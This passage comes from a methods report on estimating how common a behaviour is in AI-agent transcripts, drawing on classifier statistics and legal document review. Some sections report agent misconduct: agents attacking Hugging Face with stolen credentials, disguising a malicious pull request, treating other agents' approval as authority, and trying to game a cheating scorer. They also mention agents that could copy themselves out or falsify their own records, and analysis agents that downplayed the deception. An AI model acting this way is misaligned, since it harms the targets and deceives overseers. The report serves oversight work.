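Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 80 conversations, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.83. This kappa compares two labellers. For more than two, Dubois and colleagues suggest Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

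Kappa does not show who was right. One person marked 15 conversations and the other marked nine, and eight of these were the same. If the first person's labels are correct, the second had a recall of 53%. If the second person's labels are correct, the first had a recall of 89%. Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. A classifier's measured recall will therefore be too high if it misses the same cases as the person whose labels it is tested against. Adding a second labeller and discussing the disagreements reduce this problem.

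### Why the tuning set cannot be the test set

Investigators improve a classifier by reading its mistakes and changing the prompt. After several rounds, the prompt fits the transcripts they reviewed, so the classifier's score on those transcripts overstates its accuracy on new ones.

Luck alone can greatly inflate the best prompt's score. Suppose an investigator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 transcripts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 95%. Similar prompts tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice, but the best prompt's score is still biased upwards.

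Dubois and colleagues widened the refusal classifier's definition of an indirect refusal to cover agents that gave up, then compared the new version with the same hand-labelled set. Reusing those labels is a reasonable way to improve a classifier, but it does not independently test the improved version. Some of the labels may also be wrong under the new definition if the people who assigned them followed the old one.

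Investigators can avoid this by splitting the labelled transcripts in two, tuning on one part and testing once on the other. If the test leads them to change the prompt again, they need fresh transcripts for the next test. They also need to repeat the test if they switch models. It is unclear which model the guide tested, because it names GPT-5 as the model under validation but attributes the results to Sonnet 4.

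The guide also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 for telling refusals from other transcripts. If this is the score for the refusal class, at least 200 of the set's 400 transcripts must have been refusals, because with fewer, a single mistake would have lowered the score below 0.998. Such a set is good for measuring recall, but not for predicting precision in an archive where refusals are rarer.

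### Correcting the count

Suppose investigators run a classifier over 1,300 transcripts and it flags 160. People label a random sample of 200 of the 1,300 and find the behaviour in 20. The classifier flagged 16 of those 20, so its recall in the sample is 80%. It left 171 of the other 180 unflagged, so its specificity is 95%.

Flags come from two sources, true cases that the classifier found and irrelevant transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

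flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = (recall + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

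In the example, the classifier flagged 160 of 1,300 transcripts, or 12.3%. The formula gives a corrected share of (0.123 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 9.7%, or about 127 transcripts. The classifier flagged about 101 of these and missed the other 25 or so. The remaining flags, about 59, are false alarms.

The correction adjusts the total but does not identify the true cases. An investigator who wants to name the agents involved still has to read the 160 flagged transcripts, and those will not include the cases the classifier missed.

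Sometimes the correction hardly changes the total. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. On 200 labelled skills, its recall was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%. The correction moved the vulnerable share from 26.1% to 26.5%. In every 1,000 skills, these rates imply about 46 missed vulnerable skills and 43 false alarms, which nearly cancel out in the total, although the false alarms make up roughly one flag in six.

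Dubois and colleagues recommend running the classifier first and then sampling transcripts from each of its categories for people to label, which makes sure that rare labels appear. But recall and specificity calculated directly from such a sample will be wrong. Suppose people label 100 of the 160 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 1,140 unflagged ones, and find 63 true cases among the flagged and two among the unflagged. Recall appears to be 63 / 65, or 97%, and specificity 98 / 135, or 73%. Correcting the count with these figures gives a negative number of cases.

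Weighting the labels corrects this. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 1.6 transcripts, and each unflagged one represents 11.4. The 63 cases among the flagged transcripts then represent about 101 cases, and the two among the unflagged represent about 23, so recall is about 82%. Their sum, about 124, also estimates the total number of cases without the Rogan–Gladen formula. But this estimate depends heavily on the two unflagged cases, and finding a third would have raised it by about 11.

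### Rare behaviour

Now suppose only five of the 1,300 transcripts show the behaviour, and the classifier has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It finds four of the five, but it also flags 1% of the other 1,295, or about 13. Only four of the about 17 flagged transcripts are real cases.

With these exact error rates, the correction converts the 17 flags back to the true count of five cases. But investigators never know the rates exactly. If they measured specificity as 99.5%, the formula would give 13 cases, and if they measured it as 98.5%, the result would be negative. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, they would have to label about 1,500 irrelevant transcripts, more than the dataset contains.

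This problem arose when *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, which occur in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, according to the paper, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed an earlier filter, 78% of which were real cases. The classifier made almost no errors on 174 of these reports that people had checked.

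Filtering makes the correction stable, but the result covers only what passed the filter. The classifier could score excellently on what remained even if the filter had excluded half of the true cases. When a behaviour is very rare in an incident, investigators do better to read every flagged transcript. Here there are only 17, and reading them gives four confirmed cases instead of an estimate that could be anywhere from zero to 13. Investigators then need a separate check on the transcripts the classifier did not flag.

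### How uncertain the corrected count is

A corrected count can look more exact than it is, because it depends on error rates that come from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected prevalence that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − P)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + P² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

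Here f is the flagged share, n the number of transcripts classified, P the corrected prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity. People labelled m₁ transcripts as relevant and m₀ as irrelevant. The first term accounts for chance variation in the flagged share, the second for uncertainty in specificity and the third for uncertainty in recall.

If the investigators knew recall and specificity exactly, the 95% interval for the 127 cases would be about 96 to 158. Because they estimated these rates from the 200 labelled transcripts, the interval is about 61 to 192. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which raises the upper end to about 201. Readers given only the number 127 would not know that the true number could be half as large or 50% larger.

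More than half of the variance comes from specificity, even though the sample contains 180 irrelevant transcripts and only 20 relevant ones. A small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect because it applies to about nine tenths of the dataset. A balanced set of 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant transcripts would widen the margin here from 66 to 75 cases on either side.

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), also affects the width of the interval. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behaviour. The smaller it is, the more dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

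Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations of a classifier with 90% recall and 70% specificity, using 1,000 items to classify and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, their 95% interval contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time, whatever its value. Intervals based on the uncorrected share of flagged items almost never contained it, except at a few prevalences where the classifier's errors cancelled out.

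They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and compared its verdicts with real users' votes. With a tenth of the votes as labels, the corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Even when an interval that wide contains the true rate, it can be of little use to someone who needs to know whether a behaviour was common.

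Human labels alone may even give a more precise estimate than the corrected classifier count. If investigators ignored the classifier and scaled up the 20 cases in their random sample of 200, they would estimate 130 cases with a margin of about 54, compared with 66 after the correction. Lee and colleagues found the same in their chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven judge models was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

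### Prediction-powered inference

Throwing away the classifier's answers would be wasteful, since it has read 1,100 transcripts that nobody labelled. Prediction-powered inference combines both sources. It measures how far the classifier's count is off in the labelled sample and subtracts that error from its count elsewhere:

estimated prevalence = flagged share in the unlabelled transcripts − (flagged share in the labelled sample − true share in the labelled sample)

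In the example, the classifier flagged 25 of the 200 labelled transcripts (12.5%), but people found 20 cases (10%), so it overcounts by 2.5 percentage points. It flagged 135 of the remaining 1,100, or 12.3%. Subtracting the overcount gives a corrected share of 9.8%, or about 127 cases again. The method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity, and it doesn't divide by a number that may be close to zero.

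A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the classifier gets. It starts from the share that people found in the labelled transcripts, then raises or lowers it depending on whether the classifier flags a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled transcripts than of the labelled ones. If the classifier is poor, its weight falls towards zero and the result relies mainly on the human labels.

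Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect. For the running example, their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following approximate results:

| Method, with the same 200 random labels | Estimated cases | 95% margin |
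|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 130 | ±54 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 127 | ±66 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 127 | ±52 |
| PPI++ | 128 | ±42 |

These margins are calculated as if the 1,300 transcripts were a sample from a larger body of activity. They would be somewhat narrower if the investigators wanted to know only about those 1,300.

On real data, the gap was wider. Chen and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, judge three sets of 414 to 494 chatbot comparisons, and used 10% of the human votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. An interval of 96 points rules out almost nothing. The judges were poor, with Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.75 for the classifier in the running example, so investigators with a good classifier can expect PPI++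 to have a smaller advantage.

Prediction-powered inference is stricter, though, because it requires the labelled sample to resemble the rest of the material, including in how common the behaviour is. Suppose the investigators instead used a balanced set of 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant transcripts. The classifier would flag 85 of the 200, so it would appear to undercount by 7.5 points. Adding this to 12.3% would give over 250 cases, about twice the true number. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 127, because recall and specificity do not depend on how many relevant transcripts are in the set. Lee and colleagues showed the same advantage in a simulation where prevalence differed between the labelled and unlabelled sets.

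PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the incident itself. Rogan–Gladen is useful when they come from an earlier incident or from a set that people enriched with relevant cases, but it then works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the labeled data and the current incident.

### When the correction fails

No correction can help if the classifier flags nothing, because the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero or less, whatever the recall. For example, the pass-or-fail check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. In such cases, only human labels can show how common the behaviour is.

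A more common mistake is to label easy cases. People who build a test set from memorable examples tend to pick blatant misconduct and obviously innocent transcripts. On such a set, the classifier in the running example might score 95% recall and 99% specificity. The correction would then reduce the 160 flags to an estimated 156 cases, when the real number is 127. The investigators would report this figure with more confidence than the raw count, although it is nearly as wrong.

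*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem on online platforms. If posts that reach many people are also harder to label, error rates from a convenient test set will not match those on the posts that most affect the total. The paper recommends drawing test items by the same random procedure as the main sample and giving them the same weights. For incident investigators, this means drawing test transcripts from the whole dataset, including the longest and most confusing ones.

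The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. With three errors in 94, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the error rates 10,000 times, but resampling does not test whether the rates differ between kinds of paper.

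Such differences matter most when investigators compare groups. Suppose two AI models each produced 650 transcripts, and 100 transcripts from each show the behaviour. The classifier's specificity is 95% for both, but its recall is 90% for the first model and 50% for the second, which expresses its plans less openly. It flags about 118 transcripts from the first and 78 from the second. If investigators correct both counts with the average recall of 70%, they get 131 and 69. The total of 200 is right, but the first model now appears to show the behaviour almost twice as often as the second, which is a larger false difference than in the raw flags.

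Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case in real data. Two judge models graded the answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But one judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden's J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

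Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but did not fully solve the problem. Rogan–Gladen then gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. The second judge's results were similar, except that its PPI++ interval barely included the true difference.

Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J separately for each group before deciding whether to share error rates between groups, and reporting the difference with its interval. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, the intervals for both judges included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. When there are too few labels to measure each group separately, investigators can report the total for the whole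 dataset and leave out the comparison.

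## Document review in lawsuits: sampling what the machine discarded

Investigators can use a corrected count to estimate how many cases a classifier missed, but to see any of those cases they have to read what it discarded. Lawyers have been doing this the longest. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers use software to set most of them aside unread. The other side knows that the discarded emails may contain evidence it needs, and can challenge the method in court.

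In the traditional form of technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these examples to rank the rest. To estimate what the software missed, people read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. This check is called an elusion test.

### Machine-assisted and manual review

Before such software, lawyers often relied on keyword searches and their own sense of when they had found enough. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 experiment in which this sense was badly wrong. David Blair and M. E. Maron asked skilled paralegals to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to 51 requests in a legal case. The paralegals stopped when they believed they had done so, but their average recall was 20%. Their precision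 was 79%, so most of the documents they retrieved were relevant and the search appeared to have worked.

Grossman and Cormack compared machine-assisted review with reading by hand, using results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search methods organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009, teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents relevant to mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers labelled samples of about 7,000 documents by hand. If a team disputed a label, a senior lawyer made the final decision. The final labels were the standard for judging both the teams and the manual reviewers.

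| Subject of the request | Recall: machine-assisted | Recall: manual | Precision: machine-assisted | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| An accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
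| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The machine-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the documents. Their advantage in precision was highly statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not significant.

The study covered two of the eleven teams, which Grossman and Cormack chose as the most likely to show that machines could improve on manual review. Cormack belonged to one of them. The results therefore show what a good machine-assisted review can achieve, but not what is typical. TREC's later overview, quoted on the blog of the legal software company CloudNine, offers some broader support. It found that several teams between 2008 and 2011 had reached recall about as high as the evaluation could reasonably measure.

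Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the manual reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged 65% of the misses to be inarguable errors and 4% to be debatable. They did the sorting themselves and had an interest in the outcome, but at least one of the errors is hard to dispute. A reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction rejected an email whose sender wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

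Recall also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In another study that Grossman and Cormack discuss, two teams of professional reviewers labelled 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. One team's recall was 77% when a senior lawyer settled disagreements between the teams, but 49% when the researchers used the company's original selection as the standard.

### The protocol in Da Silva Moore

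In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2012) approved this kind of review for what he believed was the first time in a published opinion. Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis Groupe and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. The parties had agreed that MSL could use predictive software, but not on how. Peck largely accepted MSL's plan.

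The parties first agreed on eight subjects that would count as relevant, including promotion, pay and pregnancy. The plaintiffs could dispute the labels that MSL's lawyers gave to the training documents.

MSL's lawyers also labelled a random control sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, enough to estimate the share of relevant emails to within two percentage points. The sample was meant to provide a baseline for recall and precision. But according to Peck's opinion, they also used it to train the software, so it was no longer an independent test.

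The lawyers then trained the software in rounds. In each round, the software suggested documents, and the lawyers checked at least 500 and corrected its labels. The stopping rule called for seven rounds, but MSL could stop earlier if the number of documents predicted to be relevant changed by less than 5% and no new ones looked highly relevant. Peck reserved the right to order more rounds if the software was still behaving oddly after the seventh.

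A stable total shows that the software's classifications have largely stopped changing, but they may still be wrong. Suppose managers discussed pay using a nickname that appears in none of the training documents. The software could miss those emails in every round, and the total would barely change.

For the elusion test, after the last round, MSL's lawyers had to read another 2,399 emails, this time from those the software had discarded. The plaintiffs objected that nobody had said how many relevant emails this sample could contain before the method was judged to have failed. Peck thought it was too early to set a number, because the content of the emails mattered too. A single "hot" document might require retraining the software, while several relevant emails that added nothing to the case might not matter.

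MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every email it read for training or testing, including those it had labelled irrelevant, unless legal privilege protected them. This let the plaintiffs look for wrong labels among documents MSL would otherwise have withheld.

Peck had rejected an earlier proposal to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000, because nobody yet knew what was in the documents below the cut-off. A district judge upheld his orders two months later, as eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* (2012) reports.

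Later protocols set stricter rules for the final test. Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered parties that used such software to sample 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded unread. A lawyer who knew the case would then label all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had labelled it before. The opponent would receive the results and copies of any relevant documents the review had missed, except privileged ones. Parties that reviewed everything by hand had to pass a similar test.

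Gilbert's order describes recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but does not set a required score. The decision also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what the opponent already has.

### Estimating what the machine missed

Suppose software flags 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. People check a sample of the flagged documents and find that 80% are relevant, so the software has found about 80,000 relevant documents. They then read 1,500 random discards and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. One percent of 900,000 is 9,000, which gives:

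recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) = about 90%

The estimate of missed documents is based on only 15 relevant documents found in the sample. The 95% interval for the share of discarded documents that were relevant runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, so the software may have missed between 5,000 and 14,800 relevant documents. Recall is therefore between roughly 84% and 94%. This calculation treats the 80% precision as exact, but an error there would have little effect on recall. If precision were 75%, recall would still be about 89%.

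Narrowing the interval takes a lot more reading. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia told parties to sample enough discards to estimate recall to within three percentage points, up to 2,500 documents. In the example above, that precision would require about 3,500 discards, so the cap would apply and the margin would be about 3.5 points.

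Recall can be low even when few of the discarded documents are relevant. If the software had flagged only 10,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant, and 1% of the other 990,000 were relevant, it would have missed 9,900 relevant documents. Its recall would be 45%, although 99% of the discards were irrelevant in both cases.

If a random sample of n discards contains nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on the share of all discards that are relevant is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a share p of the discards is relevant, the chance that the sample includes no relevant ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

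An investigator who reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing relevant can rule out that well over 1% of the unflagged transcripts are relevant, but not that about 1% are. Even if MSL's final sample of 2,399 emails had contained nothing relevant, the emails it discarded could still have included about 3,700 relevant ones.

When the behaviour is rare, recall can be low even within these limits. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 17 of 1,300 transcripts, and four of them were real cases. Suppose investigators read 300 of the other 1,283 and find nothing. The classifier could still have missed up to 11 cases, so its recall could be as low as 27%. The limit of 11 is slightly lower than the rule of three suggests because the investigators have read almost a quarter of the unflagged transcripts.

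The rule also works only if whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant item. The manual reviewers at TREC missed between 20% and 75% of relevant items, depending on the request. If a reader recognises only half of them and finds none in 300 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

### Generative models as reviewers

Generative models, like the classifiers in safety investigations, work from written instructions instead of labelled examples. They can also make the final decision on each document, while traditional software usually selects documents for a lawyer to read.

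*EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), an article by TransPerfect Legal, a company that sells legal services, describes one of the earliest public examples of generative AI in document review. In 2025, Tesla and the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law proposed a discovery protocol that named generative AI as an agreed way to decide which documents were relevant.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over such a review in a California federal court. LinkedIn had let a commercial tool, Relativity aiR, make the final relevance decisions while people checked samples of its work. The plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn asked for the results of those checks, including the estimated share of discarded documents that were relevant. On 30 June 2026 the court refused their request because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn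 had handed over.

This is difficult for plaintiffs because an elusion estimate is among the most direct evidence of such a deficiency. They may still find gaps in other ways, for example if a witness mentions an important email the plaintiffs never received.

Lawyers have mostly read the ruling as a sign that the existing rules apply. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) concludes that the court treated generative review as a form of technology-assisted review and did not hold it to a higher standard of disclosure. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), LinkedIn's review was defensible because of the sampling and validation around the tool, not because of the tool. But the court accepted a description of those checks without requiring their results, so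 the ruling provides little evidence of how accurate the tool was.

Other courts have let opponents see more. Two days after the LinkedIn ruling, according to Berman and colleagues, a court in the same district ordered Uber to give the US Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had labelled irrelevant. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, Uber had benefited from a similar order in 2025, which let it inspect samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items their lawyers had marked as relevant.

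Parties can also agree to more disclosure than a court would order. Kelly Twigger, who hosts a podcast on discovery, describes a lawsuit in which the parties agreed on separate validation calculations for generative AI. They also agreed that anyone who used it to choose which documents to hand over must disclose the prompts. Twigger said she would never have agreed to such terms.

Malhotra and Lombardo (2026), two practitioners, see the LinkedIn ruling as part of an emerging set of rules for generative review. The Association of Certified E-Discovery Specialists, a professional body, published their post, *The Scaffolding*, but has not adopted their opinion as a standard.

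Researchers also disagree about how well the generative tools work. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR reached 88% recall on 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive, against 64% for an older machine-learning tool from the same vendor. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) and found that Redgrave had not treated the tools equally. A document selected by the older tool counted only if junior lawyers had also marked it relevant, while aiR's selections counted without this check. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that Redgrave's expert considered relevant, which limited the older tool's recall however well it searched.

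When the junior lawyers made the final decisions for both tools, recall was 64% for the older tool and about 60% for aiR. Without the lawyers, recall was 97% for the older tool and 88% for aiR. The second comparison makes the older tool look better than it was, because that tool had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Only about 9% of these can have been relevant, compared with 29% of aiR's selection.

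Cormack and Grossman also trained a machine-learning method they had previously published on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, and it performed about as well as aiR. They are not neutral judges of their own method. Redgrave's expert labelled a sample that contained only 73 relevant documents, and the 95% interval for aiR's recall runs from 78% to 94%. The study covers one widely publicized legal matter, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential. The study supports the view that generative review can match established methods, but not that it is generally better.

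### Where safety investigations differ

Recall of 80% may be enough in a lawsuit if the missing documents mostly repeat the others, but in a safety investigation a single missed event may be the only one that matters. Suppose a classifier leaves 1,140 transcripts unflagged, and one of them shows an agent copying itself to an outside server. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including that transcript. An elusion test can show how well a sweep worked overall, but it is a poor way to look for a single event, so investigators still need separate, targeted searches for the worst things an agent could have done.

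Transcripts also take much longer to read than emails. At its fastest, Cormack's TREC team judged about 20 documents a minute. At that rate, someone could check 1,500 discarded emails in 75 minutes. If reading one context window of 200,000 tokens takes ten hours, reading 300 would take 3,000 hours.

Sampling short passages is much quicker, since someone could read 300 passages of 1,500 words in about 30 hours. But if the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation averaged five million tokens, they would contain over three million such passages. A reviewer could find nothing relevant in 300 of them while more than 30,000 relevant ones remained. A short passage also may not reveal misconduct that unfolds over several days.

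A safety investigation also usually lacks an opponent who wants to find what the reader missed. The plaintiffs suing MSL had worked there, so they had some idea of what records it kept. They also had a reason to look for errors and a judge who could order another round of training. OpenAI could comment on METR's work, but a company under investigation has little incentive to point out misconduct by its agents that investigators missed. Investigators could ask an outsider to draw a random sample of the discards and label it blind, as Gilbert's order required the expert to do. This would work only if the developer gave the outsider access to the transcripts.

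The chicken and peanut orders both assume someone has already established that the collection is complete. Safety investigators have to test for completeness themselves, for example by tracing messages to the transcripts that should contain them.

Investigators also have to consider that an agent may have falsified its own record. People forge and destroy documents too, but the sender and recipient of an email may each have a copy, which makes a forgery easier to expose. If a classifier discards a falsified transcript as harmless and the elusion sample includes it, a human reader may also believe the false result and label the transcript irrelevant. The test would then count the classifier's error as a correct decision, unless the reader also checked records the agent could not control.

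## Adding a second reader, model or human

During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a pull request (a proposed code change) to one of the company's private repositories. The change was malicious, but the agent titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine test, and added a note asking people not to merge it. An analysis agent wrote up the episode for METR without clearly stating that this was deceptive, and METR considers the write-up substantially misleading.

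The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode. It said the write-up may have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the repository's owner too.

The board consisted of other agents, most of which were attacking Hugging Face themselves, and they had no authority to approve anything. Sometimes an agent barely sought their approval. METR describes one that announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Other agents understood that permission had to come from elsewhere. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

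METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and adopted the attackers' point of view, so an investigator who trusted the review would have toned down a description that was already too mild.

### When two readers make the same mistake

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of the relevant passages. If their errors are independent, the second reader misses a fifth of what the first one missed, so 4% of the passages escape both. If the two readers miss exactly the same passages, the figure stays at 20%. Errors that two readers tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors, and the following formula covers the cases in between:

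share missed by both = q² + φ × q(1 − q)

Here q is the share each reader misses and φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent readers to 1 for identical ones. With q at 20% and φ at 0.5, both readers miss the same 12%. Adding the second reader raises recall from 80% to 88%, half the gain an independent second reader would give.

Investigators also have to decide what to do when the readers disagree. The table shows the options for 1,000 passages, 100 of them relevant, assuming each reader finds 80 of the relevant passages and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

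| Passages that investigators accept | Relevant passages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a single reader | 80 | 45 |
| Flagged by either of two independent readers | 96 | 88 |
| Flagged by both of two independent readers | 64 | 2 |
| Flagged by either or both of two identical readers | 80 | 45 |

In a search for serious misconduct, it makes sense for investigators to accept anything that either reader flags, because people can weed out the false alarms later. If a report will accuse particular agents, it makes more sense to accept only what both readers flag. When the two readers are identical, both rules give the same result as using one reader, but an investigator who sees two models agree on every passage may still become more confident.

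There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Using only these questions avoids counting two models as similar merely because both can answer easy ones. If a question has four options and both models pick at random among the three wrong ones, they will agree a third of the time.

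The paper found substantial correlation, which was higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture and for models that were individually accurate. Two other measures of agreement gave similar results.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. As the paper acknowledges, one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, so two good models may both choose it without having the same flaw. The measure also can't be applied directly to yes-or-no classifiers, because two classifiers that are both wrong about a transcript must have given the same answer. For these, investigators need to know how often both are wrong about the same transcript.

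The result for accurate models is a problem for investigators, who will want to use the two best models they can get. The models in the paper are now old, but it concludes that models' errors become more alike as their performance improves, which gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

The agents on the message board are an example of a shared error. Hundreds of them worked on ways to trick a scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. According to METR, they got the idea of this check from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and OpenAI never ran it. They could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. The agents had also been talking to one another, so their agreement was evidence of little more than a shared source.

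A second model that reviews a written summary may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own text, or similar text, above other text. A second copy of Sol may rate Sol's summary as clear and sensible for the same reasons that Sol wrote it that way. To measure this, investigators could have two models summarise the same transcripts, remove the names and have each model grade both summaries. A person who has read the transcripts would also grade them, since a model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better. If each model prefers its own and the person considers them equally good, the preference is probably a bias.

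### Estimating what both readers missed

The overlap between what two readers find gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see what share of the next catch is already marked.

Suppose model A finds 40 real cases of a behaviour, model B finds 30 without seeing A's results, and 24 cases appear on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40 cases, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the cases there are, its 30 finds imply a total of 50:

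estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different cases, so an estimated four are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the 95% interval for the total extends to about 55 cases.

The calculation assumes that a case A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. Suppose there were really 80 cases, and in 30 of them the agents used code words that neither model understood. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 cases with 24 in common, and the formula would still give 50. The investigators would think they had found 92% of the cases when they had found about 58%.

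The estimate can also be too high. If A is good at reading code and B at reading messages, they may share only 12 finds, and the estimate rises to 100. False alarms also inflate it. If the six cases that only B reported are all mistakes, B has 24 real finds, all of which A also found, and the estimate drops to 40. People therefore have to confirm the finds before using the formula, and decide when two differently worded entries describe the same event.

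It is safest to treat the estimated total from two language models as a minimum, since the models probably share some blind spots. Adding a third model can reveal some of this dependence, because each pair of models should give a similar total if their misses are independent. It cannot reveal a blind spot that all three share. A person reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is more likely to reveal one, provided it is not too rare and the person does not share it.

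### Making a second model more useful

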